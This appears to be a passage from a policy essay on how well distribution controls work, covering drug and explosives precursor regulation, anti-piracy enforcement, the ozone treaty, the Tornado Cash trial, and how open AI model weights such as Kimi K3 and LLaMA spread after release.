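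That founder, Roman Storm, went on trial in New York in the summer of 2025. Prosecutors had narrowed one of the charges that spring, after the Justice Department told them in a memo to avoid "regulation by prosecution" of the cryptocurrency industry. According to Venable (2025), they then focused on the claim that Storm had helped to transmit money he knew to be criminal. On 6 August the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions (Willkie, *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted*, 2025).

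The prosecution's case covered much more than writing software. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes Storm and his partners as paying for essential infrastructure, promoting the service and taking more than $12 million in profits. It also says Storm continued after the FBI publicly linked some of the money to North Korea. The jury did not have to decide whether publishing the code alone would have been a crime.

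## Do controls on physical inputs work better?

Making a synthetic drug or a homemade bomb requires particular chemicals, whereas copying a gun file or an encryption program takes no scarce materials. Governments can control these chemicals, called precursors, even when they cannot trace the product. Some of these controls have had larger measured effects than any restriction on files, though many of the effects were brief. In California, hospital admissions linked to methamphetamine halved after the US government closed two chemical suppliers in 1995, but were close to their old level within 18 months.

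A control on a physical input works only while producers cannot replace that input, whether it is a chemical, the almost finished frame in a gun kit or the computing hardware that AI models run on.

### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

In the 1990s, American producers of methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that these chemicals were promising targets for control because making them takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so production is concentrated. The drug's other ingredients, by contrast, have many substitutes.

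In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the sudden closure as a natural experiment. They looked for abrupt changes afterward in the drug's price and purity in California, along with hospital admissions, arrests and crime.

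| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | −35% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
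| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | −55% | – |
| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall | – |

If the prices were not adjusted for purity, buyers were soon paying the old price for a much weaker drug, which may explain why hospital admissions took longer to return to their earlier level.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of such controls, including this one. They report that hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change when those for methamphetamine fell, so a general change in how hospitals recorded drug use is unlikely to explain the drop.

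The effect of the closures is harder to separate from that of a federal law that came into force the same year and increased the DEA's oversight of suppliers. The review counts the law and the closures as two successes, but the studies of each probably measured the same collapse in supply. The studies of the law found a 48% fall in California's hospital admissions and a 51% fall in arrests, almost the same as the figures for the closures.

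Crime did not fall, which is surprising because far fewer of the people arrested were using the drug. Methamphetamine may have caused less of California's crime than people assumed. Or some users may have stolen more to pay the higher price, which would have offset any drop in crime from others using less.

### How much harm did the 1995 action prevent?

Harold Pollack, a public health researcher, called the benefits "rather fleeting" in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*. He was right, but a temporary fall in harm can still be worthwhile, and a rough calculation gives an idea of its size.

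Suppose hospital admissions fell by 50% at once and then rose steadily back to their earlier level over 18 months. The average reduction would be 25%, so the action would have prevented as many admissions as California normally had in four and a half months. A permanent rule that cut admissions by 5% would take seven and a half years to prevent as many.

The true figure could be higher or lower, since recovery may not have been steady. Some users may only have postponed a hospital visit, which would make it lower. But methamphetamine use had been rising before the action, so even a return to the early 1995 level may have been an improvement on what would otherwise have happened. The calculation also leaves out the operation's cost. Still, the benefit looks large for closing two companies, even though it did not last.

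### Limits on cold medicines

According to Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, each federal law on precursors led producers to switch to whatever remained unregulated, and many small laboratories came to depend on ordinary cold medicines. A 1988 law regulated the chemicals as bulk powder but not as processed products such as tablets. Congress restricted some tablets in 1993, then tightened the rules on medicines in 1996 and 2000 but exempted blister packs both times.

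Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required buyers to show identification, and 24 states made shops keep a logbook. The federal government followed with its own limits in 2006.

The states restricted sales at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had done so with states that had not yet. They needed this comparison because police were already finding fewer laboratories before most of the laws began. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36% and production capacity within a state by about 26%. The logbooks may have helped police find some of the remaining laboratories, in which case the true reduction was slightly larger.

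Even so, methamphetamine did not become scarcer. Its price averaged $49 a gram before the laws. Estimates of the change ranged from a fall of about $2 to a rise of about $3, too small to distinguish from chance. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. The researchers also found no fall in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, and no change in drug arrests.

One reason is that the small laboratories supplied only part of the market. The DEA estimated that they produced 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, while more than half probably came from Mexico. A 26% cut in domestic capacity would have removed roughly a tenth of the national supply, which importers could readily replace. Giommoni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, who estimated that the controls more than doubled the cost of US production, but that extra imports from Mexico cancelled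 62% to 83% of the effect on prices.

Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) found far fewer small methamphetamine laboratories afterwards but no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

These laws still did some good, because home laboratories expose neighbours to toxic waste and fires. Their effect on crime is less clear. D'Este, an economist, concluded in a working paper that the sales limits reduced drug abuse and related crime. Giommoni and colleagues say the later version of that study found that burglary, theft and assault rose by about 3%. The direction of the effect may be wrong in one of these accounts.

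### Where the production went

Suppliers and producers crossed borders several times to get around the controls. In Operation Northern Star, agents arrested six executives of three Canadian chemical companies that had knowingly sold pseudoephedrine in bulk to American methamphetamine producers (DEA 2026). Canada tightened its rules in 2003 and 2004, but the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose after the first two stages. Giommoni and colleagues think Mexican producers filled the gap.

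Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine from 2005 and banned it in 2008. Some methamphetamine production then returned to the United States, with many producers relocating from Mexico to California in 2008 and early 2009, according to the Department of Justice's *Pseudoephedrine Smurfing Fuels Surge in Large-Scale Methamphetamine Production in California*. "Smurfing" means sending many people to buy small legal amounts from different pharmacies. American sales limits were evidently less of an obstacle to organised groups than Mexico's ban.

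The return to California did not last either. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that American production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, by which time Mexico was the main supplier. Yet between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66, and average purity rose from 56% to 92%. Controls had helped move production out of the United States, but buyers there got a cheaper and stronger drug.

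The Czech Republic had a similar experience after it restricted sales of medicines in 2009. In *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, Petruželka and Barták (2020) found no overall change in methamphetamine arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but they saw more organised criminals and foreign groups in a market where small producers had been typical. Restrictions that drive out small producers can therefore leave the trade to groups that are harder to stop.

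### Do the results fit a pattern?

If supplier concentration is what matters, closing a large supplier should work better than restricting thousands of shops. The counts in Giommoni and colleagues' review suggest that it does.

| Where the control applied | Controls studied | Effective |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closure of a supplier | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |

The numbers are small, and researchers may have chosen to study the closures because they were dramatic. The comparison also makes the retail rules look more effective than it should, because several were counted as successes for reducing the number of laboratories, with no sign that people used less of the drug. The 23 controls that failed mostly covered chemicals that producers were not using, affected only small producers, or left another source open.

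The Mexican government's closure of a pharmaceutical company in 2007 resembles the 1995 case. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. According to the review, the effects of methamphetamine controls lasted two years at most, but some of its own entries contradict this. For example, surveys in the United States still showed lower use in 2014, seven years after the closure.

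Heroin and cocaine fit the pattern less well. After the United States regulated a chemical used in cocaine production in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little recovery for at least seven years. An earlier control disrupted the heroin supply for two to five years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that heroin and cocaine producers have fewer substitute chemicals and cannot relocate as easily.

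The cocaine result deserves some caution because three of the four studies on cocaine and heroin had the same lead author, and other changes in the drug trade could have coincided with the 2006 rule. Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test. Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so if the rule disrupted production there, prices should have jumped in Europe and elsewhere too. Until someone runs it, the evidence that controls have lasting effects is weaker than the evidence that they can cause a sharp shock.

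### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Many chemicals that can go into a homemade bomb are also used in gardening, cleaning and workshops. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, is meant to keep them from attackers without stopping lawful trade.

Members of the public may not buy, possess or use restricted chemicals above a set strength, but a member state may license people to have some of them at higher strengths. The authorities must consider whether the applicant has a genuine need and whether a safer alternative would do. They must also screen the applicant for security risks, including by checking for a criminal record, according to the news site EUbusiness. Businesses do not need a licence, but the seller must ask them for proof of identity, their trade and the intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months.

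A second list covers chemicals that anyone may buy but that sellers must monitor. Shops and online marketplaces must report within 24 hours any suspicious attempt to buy a chemical on either list, even if they refuse the sale. They must also report significant thefts and losses.

The reporting duty may be more useful against bombers than similar rules are against drug producers. A drug producer buys repeatedly and can pay a criminal supplier. A lone attacker may not know any criminal suppliers, so a single report from a shop could lead the police to the attacker. But attackers can turn to weapons that need no chemicals, such as knives and vehicles.

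Official assessments provide little evidence of the controls' effect. In the preamble to the 2019 regulation, lawmakers wrote that the 2013 rules had helped to reduce the threat but needed strengthening. The European Commission lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. These all happened after the 2013 rules took effect, so the rules left gaps. The list doesn't include would-be attackers who gave up or were caught first, and their number is unknown from this evidence.

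The 2019 regulation required the Commission to evaluate it by February 2026, but there appears to be no published estimate of its effect on attacks. One would be hard to make because attacks are so rare. Suppose Europe would normally average five such attacks every five years, each independent of the others. Even if the regulation did nothing, there would be about a one in eight chance of two or fewer in that time. A fall from five to two would therefore be weak evidence that the regulation had worked. Counts of suspicious purchases would be as hard to interpret as seizure counts.

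### When does an input control last?

Having few suppliers makes a sudden shock possible, as in 1995, but it must also be hard for others to enter the trade. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attributed the DEA's success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They warned that this success might be difficult to repeat where supply was less centralised.

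The control also weakens if producers can use a substitute. Chemists now make "designer precursors", which are created to fall outside the rules and often have no lawful use. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* reports a similar cycle. Until 2021 producers increasingly used one group of precursors, but after some of these came under international control, producers in some countries seem to have returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Worldwide seizures of methamphetamine tripled between 2014 and 2024, although governments reported intercepting 85% less of its precursors.

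Regulators struggle to keep up with these changes. EUDA assessed nine precursors in 2025, and EU controls on them took effect on 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). Producers who followed the process had at least eight months to look for alternatives. Regulating whole families of similar chemicals could shorten this delay, but would affect more lawful users.

Those users also have to be able to manage the checks. A company that buys chemicals by the tonne can handle a licence and records, but someone with a cold may have to show identification or, under a law like Mississippi's, see a doctor to buy medicine. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* treats this inconvenience as a drawback of the policy, and legislators should too. It is easier to justify when the rule reduces drug use than when it mainly moves production elsewhere.

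Cooperation abroad matters most when suppliers are in another country, as with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that Mexican groups make largely from Chinese chemicals. Annual American deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov and colleagues (2026) suggest that a major disruption in supply, possibly linked to Chinese government action, explains much of the fall. They found that mentions of shortages on Reddit jumped in mid-2023, about when deaths began to decline. Deaths also fell in Canada around the same time, despite its different drug policies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

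The Canadian comparison makes it less likely that American policy alone caused the decline, but it does not rule out causes that the two countries share. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions one possible explanation, that many of the people at highest risk had already died, which could have happened in both countries. Even if supply did fall sharply, the evidence that Chinese controls caused the fall is indirect.

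China's recent export permits cannot explain the fall, because they came later. China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada in November 2025, then added three in May 2026 and two more that September, according to Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Each expansion came around the time of a meeting between the Chinese and US presidents, so the controls may depend on the two countries staying on good terms.

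They also depend on a shipment's destination. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) notes that exporters do not need these permits for most other countries, so the same chemicals could reach Mexico indirectly. NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, reported in *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) that observed precursor shipments had declined as Mexico tightened its own controls. But its later paper, *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), found that overall volume had stayed broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, companies, chemicals and intermediary countries had changed.

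## Why does enforcement fail where compliance does not pay?

A seller, host or publisher that complies with a distribution control gives something up, usually for somebody else's benefit. Companies often comply anyway because they have customers and assets to lose. People who give files away have less to lose and are harder to find. File sharing is a good test of how much these differences matter, because record companies, film studios and governments have tried almost everything against it since 1999.

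### A simple model of compliance

The usual starting point is an economic theory of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Criminals need not have unusual motives, since their costs and benefits may simply differ from other people's. For distribution controls, the idea reduces to one line. A person complies if

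C < B + p × F

- C is the cost of complying, such as lost sales, the expense of checking customers, or the satisfaction a volunteer gives up by not publishing.
- B is the benefit of complying, such as keeping a licence or a bank account.
- p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish someone who breaks the rule.
- F is the penalty, measured by how much it would hurt that particular person.

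Multiplying p by F gives the expected penalty. A one in ten chance of a $10,000 fine, for example, costs $1,000 on average.

A fine can't take more than a person has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people who cause harm but cannot pay what a court says they owe. A larger award gives these "judgment proof" people no further reason to be careful.

Two invented cases show the effect. A company makes $200,000 a year selling a restricted product. If it stopped, it would keep a $50,000 contract with a cautious retailer. A volunteer publishes a design file for free and would take it down only if somebody offered $2,000. The government sets a fine of $500,000 and then doubles it.

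| | Company | Volunteer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of complying (C) | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Benefit of complying (B) | $50,000 | $0 |
| Chance of punishment (p) | 20% | 1% |
| Most the offender can pay | $5 million | $5,000 |
| Expected penalty, $500,000 fine | $100,000 | $50 |
| Expected penalty, $1 million fine | $200,000 | $50 |

The company keeps selling under the first fine because $50,000 plus $100,000 is less than $200,000. It stops under the doubled fine. The volunteer ignores both fines and would ignore one of $100 million, although compliance would cost the volunteer only a hundredth of what it costs the company. To change the volunteer's mind with fines alone, the government would have to raise the chance of punishment from 1% to more than 40%.

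Prison is different because it also hurts people who have no money. If the volunteer considered a prison term as bad as losing $100,000, a 1% chance of it would be equivalent to losing $1,000, about half of what the government needs. A term twice as bad would be just enough in theory.

The volunteer is both hard to find and unable to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating these two problems, which economists have often treated as one. The distinction matters in practice because better detective work helps find offenders who are hiding but does little to recover money from those who have none.

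Becker's model does little to explain why people obey laws that nobody enforces. It puts a person's willingness to break the law into a catch-all term with lawful income and other factors, which leaves room for norms but does not explain them. In a 2023 survey of more than 25,000 people in the EU, 93% agreed that creators should be able to protect their rights and be paid. Yet 48% of those aged 15 to 24 thought it acceptable to get content illegally for personal use, compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026, *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*). Many users are also sometimes unsure whether a source is legal, and a penalty can't deter people who don't know they are breaking a rule.

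A penalty can even encourage people with ideological motives. Prosecuting someone who publishes gun files to make a political point brings them publicity, which may be part of what they want.

### Likelier punishment or harsher punishment?

In Becker's model, a 10% chance of losing $10,000 deters as much as a 1% chance of losing $100,000. The second is much cheaper for the state because it needs fewer police and trials. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders.

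Most of the evidence suggests that raising the chance of punishment deters crime more than making punishment harsher. Becker cited early studies of seven serious crimes in which the likelihood of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. He inferred that offenders like taking risks, but they may instead think little about distant punishments. *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a later review, reports that most studies find that both the probability and severity of punishment deter crime, with severity having the smaller effect.

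This research is mainly about crimes such as robbery and theft, so it may not apply exactly to publishing a file. But it suggests that a 20-year maximum sentence for putting a printable gun file online will do little to deter people if the authorities rarely identify uploaders.

### Napster and the lawsuits against users

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs were stored on users' machines, but users found them through an index on the company's servers, which made Napster a good control point. Record companies sued within months, and in July 2001, under court orders to keep infringing songs off the service, Napster shut the service down.

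Closing Napster removed the participant with the most to lose and showed designers the risk of relying on a central index that could be switched off. Users moved to services such as Kazaa and Gnutella, which had no such index. Some of these services still had companies behind them, and in 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against one, Grokster. By then people were also using BitTorrent, a file-sharing method that any programmer could build into free software.

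Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) attributes at least part of the decline to file sharing.

From 2003 the American record industry also sued individual users. Research from 2006 found that people who shared many files cut back far more than people who shared a few, possibly because they thought they were more likely to be sued. But most of the music remained available. A song disappears from a network only when everyone stops sharing it, so deterring most users may do little to reduce what the rest can find.

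Very large penalties added little deterrence. In 2009 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs. An appeals court later set the sum at $222,000, which she said she also could not pay.

The threat of legal action can wear off quickly. In Sweden, music sales rose by 36% after a 2009 law made it easier to identify file sharers and take them to court, but they were back to normal six months later because the authorities had hardly enforced the law. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, list this among several studies in which action against users raised lawful sales, at least for a time.

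### Did France's warnings work?

In 2009 France adopted a "three strikes" law, known as Hadopi after the agency that ran it. The agency sent a warning for each of the first two offences. After a third within a year, it could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the person's internet connection for up to a month.

Danaher, Smith and colleagues compared iTunes music sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. Sales had followed similar trends in all six countries until March 2009, when the French parliament began a noisy debate on the bill. From then until May 2011, French sales were 22% to 25% higher than the comparison predicted. The rise began about a year and a half before the agency sent its first warning, so the early buyers were responding to publicity about the law.

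The researchers also expected sales to rise most in the most pirated genres. Sales of rap and hip-hop rose by about 30%, compared with 7% for a group that included classical and jazz. This matches their expectation, but by the study's own conservative test, either increase could easily be due to chance. Digital sales were also only about a fifth of the French music market in 2011, so a 25% increase in them would have raised total sales by roughly 4%. An international music industry body paid one of the researchers to present the results, though the team did the research independently.

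*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) used surveys of French internet users and found that people who thought detection likely were no less inclined to share files illegally than people who thought it unlikely. Hadopi, the French anti-piracy agency, monitored only peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent. People who knew many other pirates tended to use channels it did not monitor, such as direct downloads.

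The agency's record helps explain why the threat was weak. By the end of 2013 it had sent 2.4 million first warnings, 250,000 second warnings and fewer than a thousand third ones. Only 54 cases had led to legal action, about one for every 44,000 first warnings. The law required random monitoring and did not let the agency single out people it had already warned, so many of them could have carried on unnoticed. The drop from first to second warnings therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the warnings worked.

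A graduated system also leaves the first offence unpunished. In Arnold and colleagues' model, somebody who has never had a warning can start pirating, wait for the first one and then decide whether to stop. A higher chance of detection may lead that person to pirate less, but it gives them no reason not to start. *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy* describes a similar model in which more detection can increase piracy, and only a heavier punishment is certain to deter. This exception to the general finding about certainty arises because early detection carries no penalty.

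The two French results are compatible if the new law frightened some people into buying music, while committed pirates learned how small the risk was or moved elsewhere. Arnold and colleagues credit public education for the extra sales. Sales began rising before the law took effect, so the agency's own campaign can't explain the start of the rise, but news coverage could. If publicity caused the increase, other countries may not be able to count on the same result. A study of graduated-response laws in six countries found no increase in cinema takings.

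### Blocking pirate sites

Lawsuits against users are expensive and unpopular, so film studios and governments turned to internet providers. In Britain, a court can order providers to block a pirate site. The site stays online, and customers can still reach it through a copy at a new address or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. But the providers are large, well-known companies with strong reasons to obey a court order.

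Danaher, Hersh and colleagues studied three rounds of website blocking by internet providers that served 98% of the British market. They used browsing records to compare heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users, before and after each order. If blocking had an effect, the heavy users should have changed their habits most.

| Date | Sites blocked | Use of other pirate sites | Use of paid streaming by people affected |
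|---|---:|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Rose | No lasting increase |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fell at some kinds of site | +8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fell | +7% to 12% |

Blocking one site sent its users to others they already knew, but blocking many meant they had to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk a virus, so some decided to pay instead. Fear of the law is a less likely explanation. After the 2013 orders, people made less use of sites that stored pirated films but not of sites that helped them share films directly. Fear should have reduced both kinds of piracy, whereas losing the blocked sites would produce this pattern because several of them had linked to the stored films.

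However, the legal alternatives changed along with the number of sites. Netflix arrived in Britain in January 2012, only four months before the first block, and paid streaming was much more popular by 2014. Some of the improvement may have come from pirates switching to better legal services.

A study from another country, probably Portugal, supports this explanation. After providers blocked pirate sites, BitTorrent users generated less internet traffic but did not spend more on paid services. Lawful streaming there was underdeveloped at the time (as reported in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*).

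Closing a single pirate site can also move some use to a lawful service where a good one exists. In November 2015 Brazilian police shut down MegafilmesHD, which had 60 million visits a month. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) found in *From Bootleg to Binge* that its users made 20% more visits to similar pirate sites, but also 6% more to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were the least likely to switch to Netflix, presumably because they could least afford it.

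The effect of a shutdown also depends on whether the files disappear. When the American authorities closed Megaupload, which stored a huge collection of pirated material, Hollywood's digital revenue rose by between 6.5% and 8.5%. The closure of Kino.to, a German site that mainly offered links, produced no such increase. New link sites soon replaced it because they did not have to rebuild a collection of files.

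The British gains of 7% to 12% were modest, amounting to about one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months for each person affected. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues followed users for only three months after each round, and their research programme receives gifts from the American film industry's trade association. A Dutch study of the Pirate Bay block found that at least 70% of the people who downloaded illegally, or intended to, did not respond to it, and that it had no lasting effect on the number of people downloading illegally.

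Later site blocking in India and Brazil raised lawful viewing by 3% to 8%, according to Marcus and colleagues. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* notes that it is unknown whether the increase lasted.

### How much did cheap streaming contribute?

A good lawful service makes it easier to comply, because people can stop pirating music and still listen to it. It can also influence people whom the authorities could never identify.

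Music piracy has fallen steeply since such services became common. The average internet user in the EU made 2.6 visits a month to music piracy sites in January 2017, but only 0.6 by the end of 2023. Visits to film piracy sites fell from 2.6 to 0.9 over the same period. Marcus and colleagues attribute both declines to cheaper and more widely available lawful content, and cite research linking piracy across countries to low purchasing power.

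Television fits the explanation too. In 2023, users in the EU visited pirate sites an average of 10.2 times a month, and half of those visits were for television. One music subscription includes most of what a listener could want, but programmes and sports are often split among several services. Marcus and colleagues mention the owner of a Spanish football club who complained of needing several subscriptions to follow his own team. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) reports the latest figures, in which total visits fell to 9.2 per user a month.

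These figures leave out a lot of television piracy. Someone who buys an illegal subscription may visit a website once and then watch through an app or a box, and that viewing is not counted. Part of the apparent fall in film piracy could also be due to people switching to apps and boxes.

Prices and availability are probably only part of the explanation, because many European countries were also blocking pirate sites in the same years. Among people who admitted using illegal sources, 43% said that lower prices might make them stop, but 61% were already paying for some lawful content. A 2020 review found that no strategy of making lawful content more attractive had cut piracy by more than 25%. It concluded that such strategies work best in combination with enforcement, which is also the most natural reading of the British results.

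### Why the ozone treaty did better

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and later to phase them out. CFCs were used worldwide in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, yet production for most uses ended in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

The Montreal Protocol made compliance worthwhile for the companies and governments that mattered most. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, was developing replacements, which it could expect to sell to its customers, often at a higher price. Governments had a reason to join because members restricted CFC trade with countries outside the treaty. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund paid many of their additional costs. Every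 member of the United Nations eventually joined.

But people further down the supply chain had less to gain from complying. In the 1990s, many American cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and converting one to use a substitute could cost hundreds of dollars. A US tax had also made legal CFCs expensive. Smugglers brought in CFCs from countries that could still make them, often labelled as recycled, and officials in Miami ranked the trade second only to illegal drugs.

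The problem returned after the global phase-out. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. Emissions fell after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. China had good reasons to remain in the treaty, but a small factory could save money by breaking the rules as long as it wasn't caught.

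### How can governments make compliance pay?

The ozone treaty offered producers a new market and governments access to trade. A distribution control can use similar rewards, or make the people who cause harm pay for it.

Liability is the most direct method. Lawsuits helped stop the kit maker Polymer80, which had a business to lose. When people have few assets, a government can require insurance or a minimum level of wealth before they take part in a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that a wealth requirement may exclude people who would have acted responsibly but aren't rich enough. Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are, and an anonymous volunteer would presumably never apply for it.

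A company has a strong reason to comply with a country's rules if access to that market is worth more than the cost of complying. Otherwise it may leave. In 2024 a French court ordered several firms whose services look up website addresses for browsers to block pirate sports streams. One of them, Cisco, withdrew its service from France instead.

Cisco's decision is easier to understand given who pays for blocking. Marcus and colleagues point out that the copyright owner who asks for a block bears none of the cost, while the provider must carry it out, sometimes within 30 minutes under Italy's system, and deal with complaints. The copyright owner therefore has little reason to be careful, even though blocking one numerical internet address can cut off tens of thousands of websites.

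*Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, argues from foreign experience that blocking can raise lawful viewing without harming lawful business or speech. Britain provides the best evidence. Its courts require technical proof that a block will be narrow, and they have recorded no serious case of excessive blocking, although the owner of a small website might never discover that a block was why visitors stopped coming. Marcus and colleagues propose that copyright owners share the cost of blocking and pay for damage to lawful sites. Providers would then lose less by complying, and copyright owners would have a reason to request fewer, more precise blocks.

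Payment firms and advertisers can withhold income from people who break the rules, much as banks could have done to the spam sellers. Many pirate sites depend on advertising income, and the European Commission has sponsored an agreement to keep advertisements off them, according to Piracy Monitor's *EUIPO report*. Withholding income affects commercial operators wherever they are, but not people who publish without trying to make money.

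A host can also gain legal protection by cooperating. Since 1998, American copyright law has shielded a host from damages for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. The host gets certainty in return for fairly little work. But it usually risks less by removing lawful material by mistake than by refusing a valid complaint, so it may remove too much. YouTube later went beyond the law's requirements and made cooperation part of its business, building a system that lets copyright owners either block a matching video or collect the advertising money from it.

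Lawful alternatives work best when they give people what they wanted from the illegal product. A music fan can get the same song from a paid service. A hobbyist who enjoys building guns can buy a numbered kit after a background check. But a felon who wants an untraceable gun can't get one from a licensed dealer, because the checks that make the sale lawful are what the felon is trying to avoid.

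## How do model weights spread, and who could stop them?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can keep them from spreading by guarding its own copies. After publication, a host can delete its copy and a cloud firm can refuse to run the model, but neither can remove the copies on other people's machines. The largest models need expensive hardware, so the firms that rent it out have some influence even after the weights have spread.

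### The path of one release

The Beijing company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, one of the most capable open-weight models of 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Training a model that large takes a lot of specialised computing, so chip suppliers and cloud firms could in principle stop a developer at this stage. But a shortage can push the developer to find substitutes. Moonshot said it had limited computing resources and that new methods had made its approach about 2.5 times as efficient, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3正式开源* (ifeng, 2026).

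In mid-July 2026 Moonshot began offering K3 over the internet, and its launch post on the Kimi website promised to release the weights by 27 July. For about a week and a half, outsiders could test the model but not copy it. British and American government testers published an assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

Moonshot uploaded the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). It used Hugging Face, the largest host for AI models, which could have refused the file or deleted it later. But anyone who had already downloaded it could post it on another host, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China, or share it through BitTorrent.

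Most users of Kimi K3 did not need to download its weights. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) reports that six overseas platforms were ready to run K3 for customers on the day of its release, and that Huawei had prepared its AI chips for it. These businesses could refuse to offer a model or check who is using it, much as a gun dealer checks a buyer.

Some users also alter the weights. They may compress the file by storing each number less precisely, which saves memory but can make the answers worse, or they may train the model further on their own data and publish the result under a new name. A host that searches only for exact copies of the original will miss both, just as a printer that checks only against a fixed list of gun files would miss an edited design.

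### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a more cautious release in 2023. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, on terms that prohibited commercial use.

About a week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. One user proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth.

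Meta sent removal requests to hosts, including Hugging Face and GitHub, and some copies came down. But Meta could not order the torrent shut down, because no company ran it. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released free software that could run a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop. A few days later, researchers at Stanford showed that adapting the same model to follow instructions cost less than $600.

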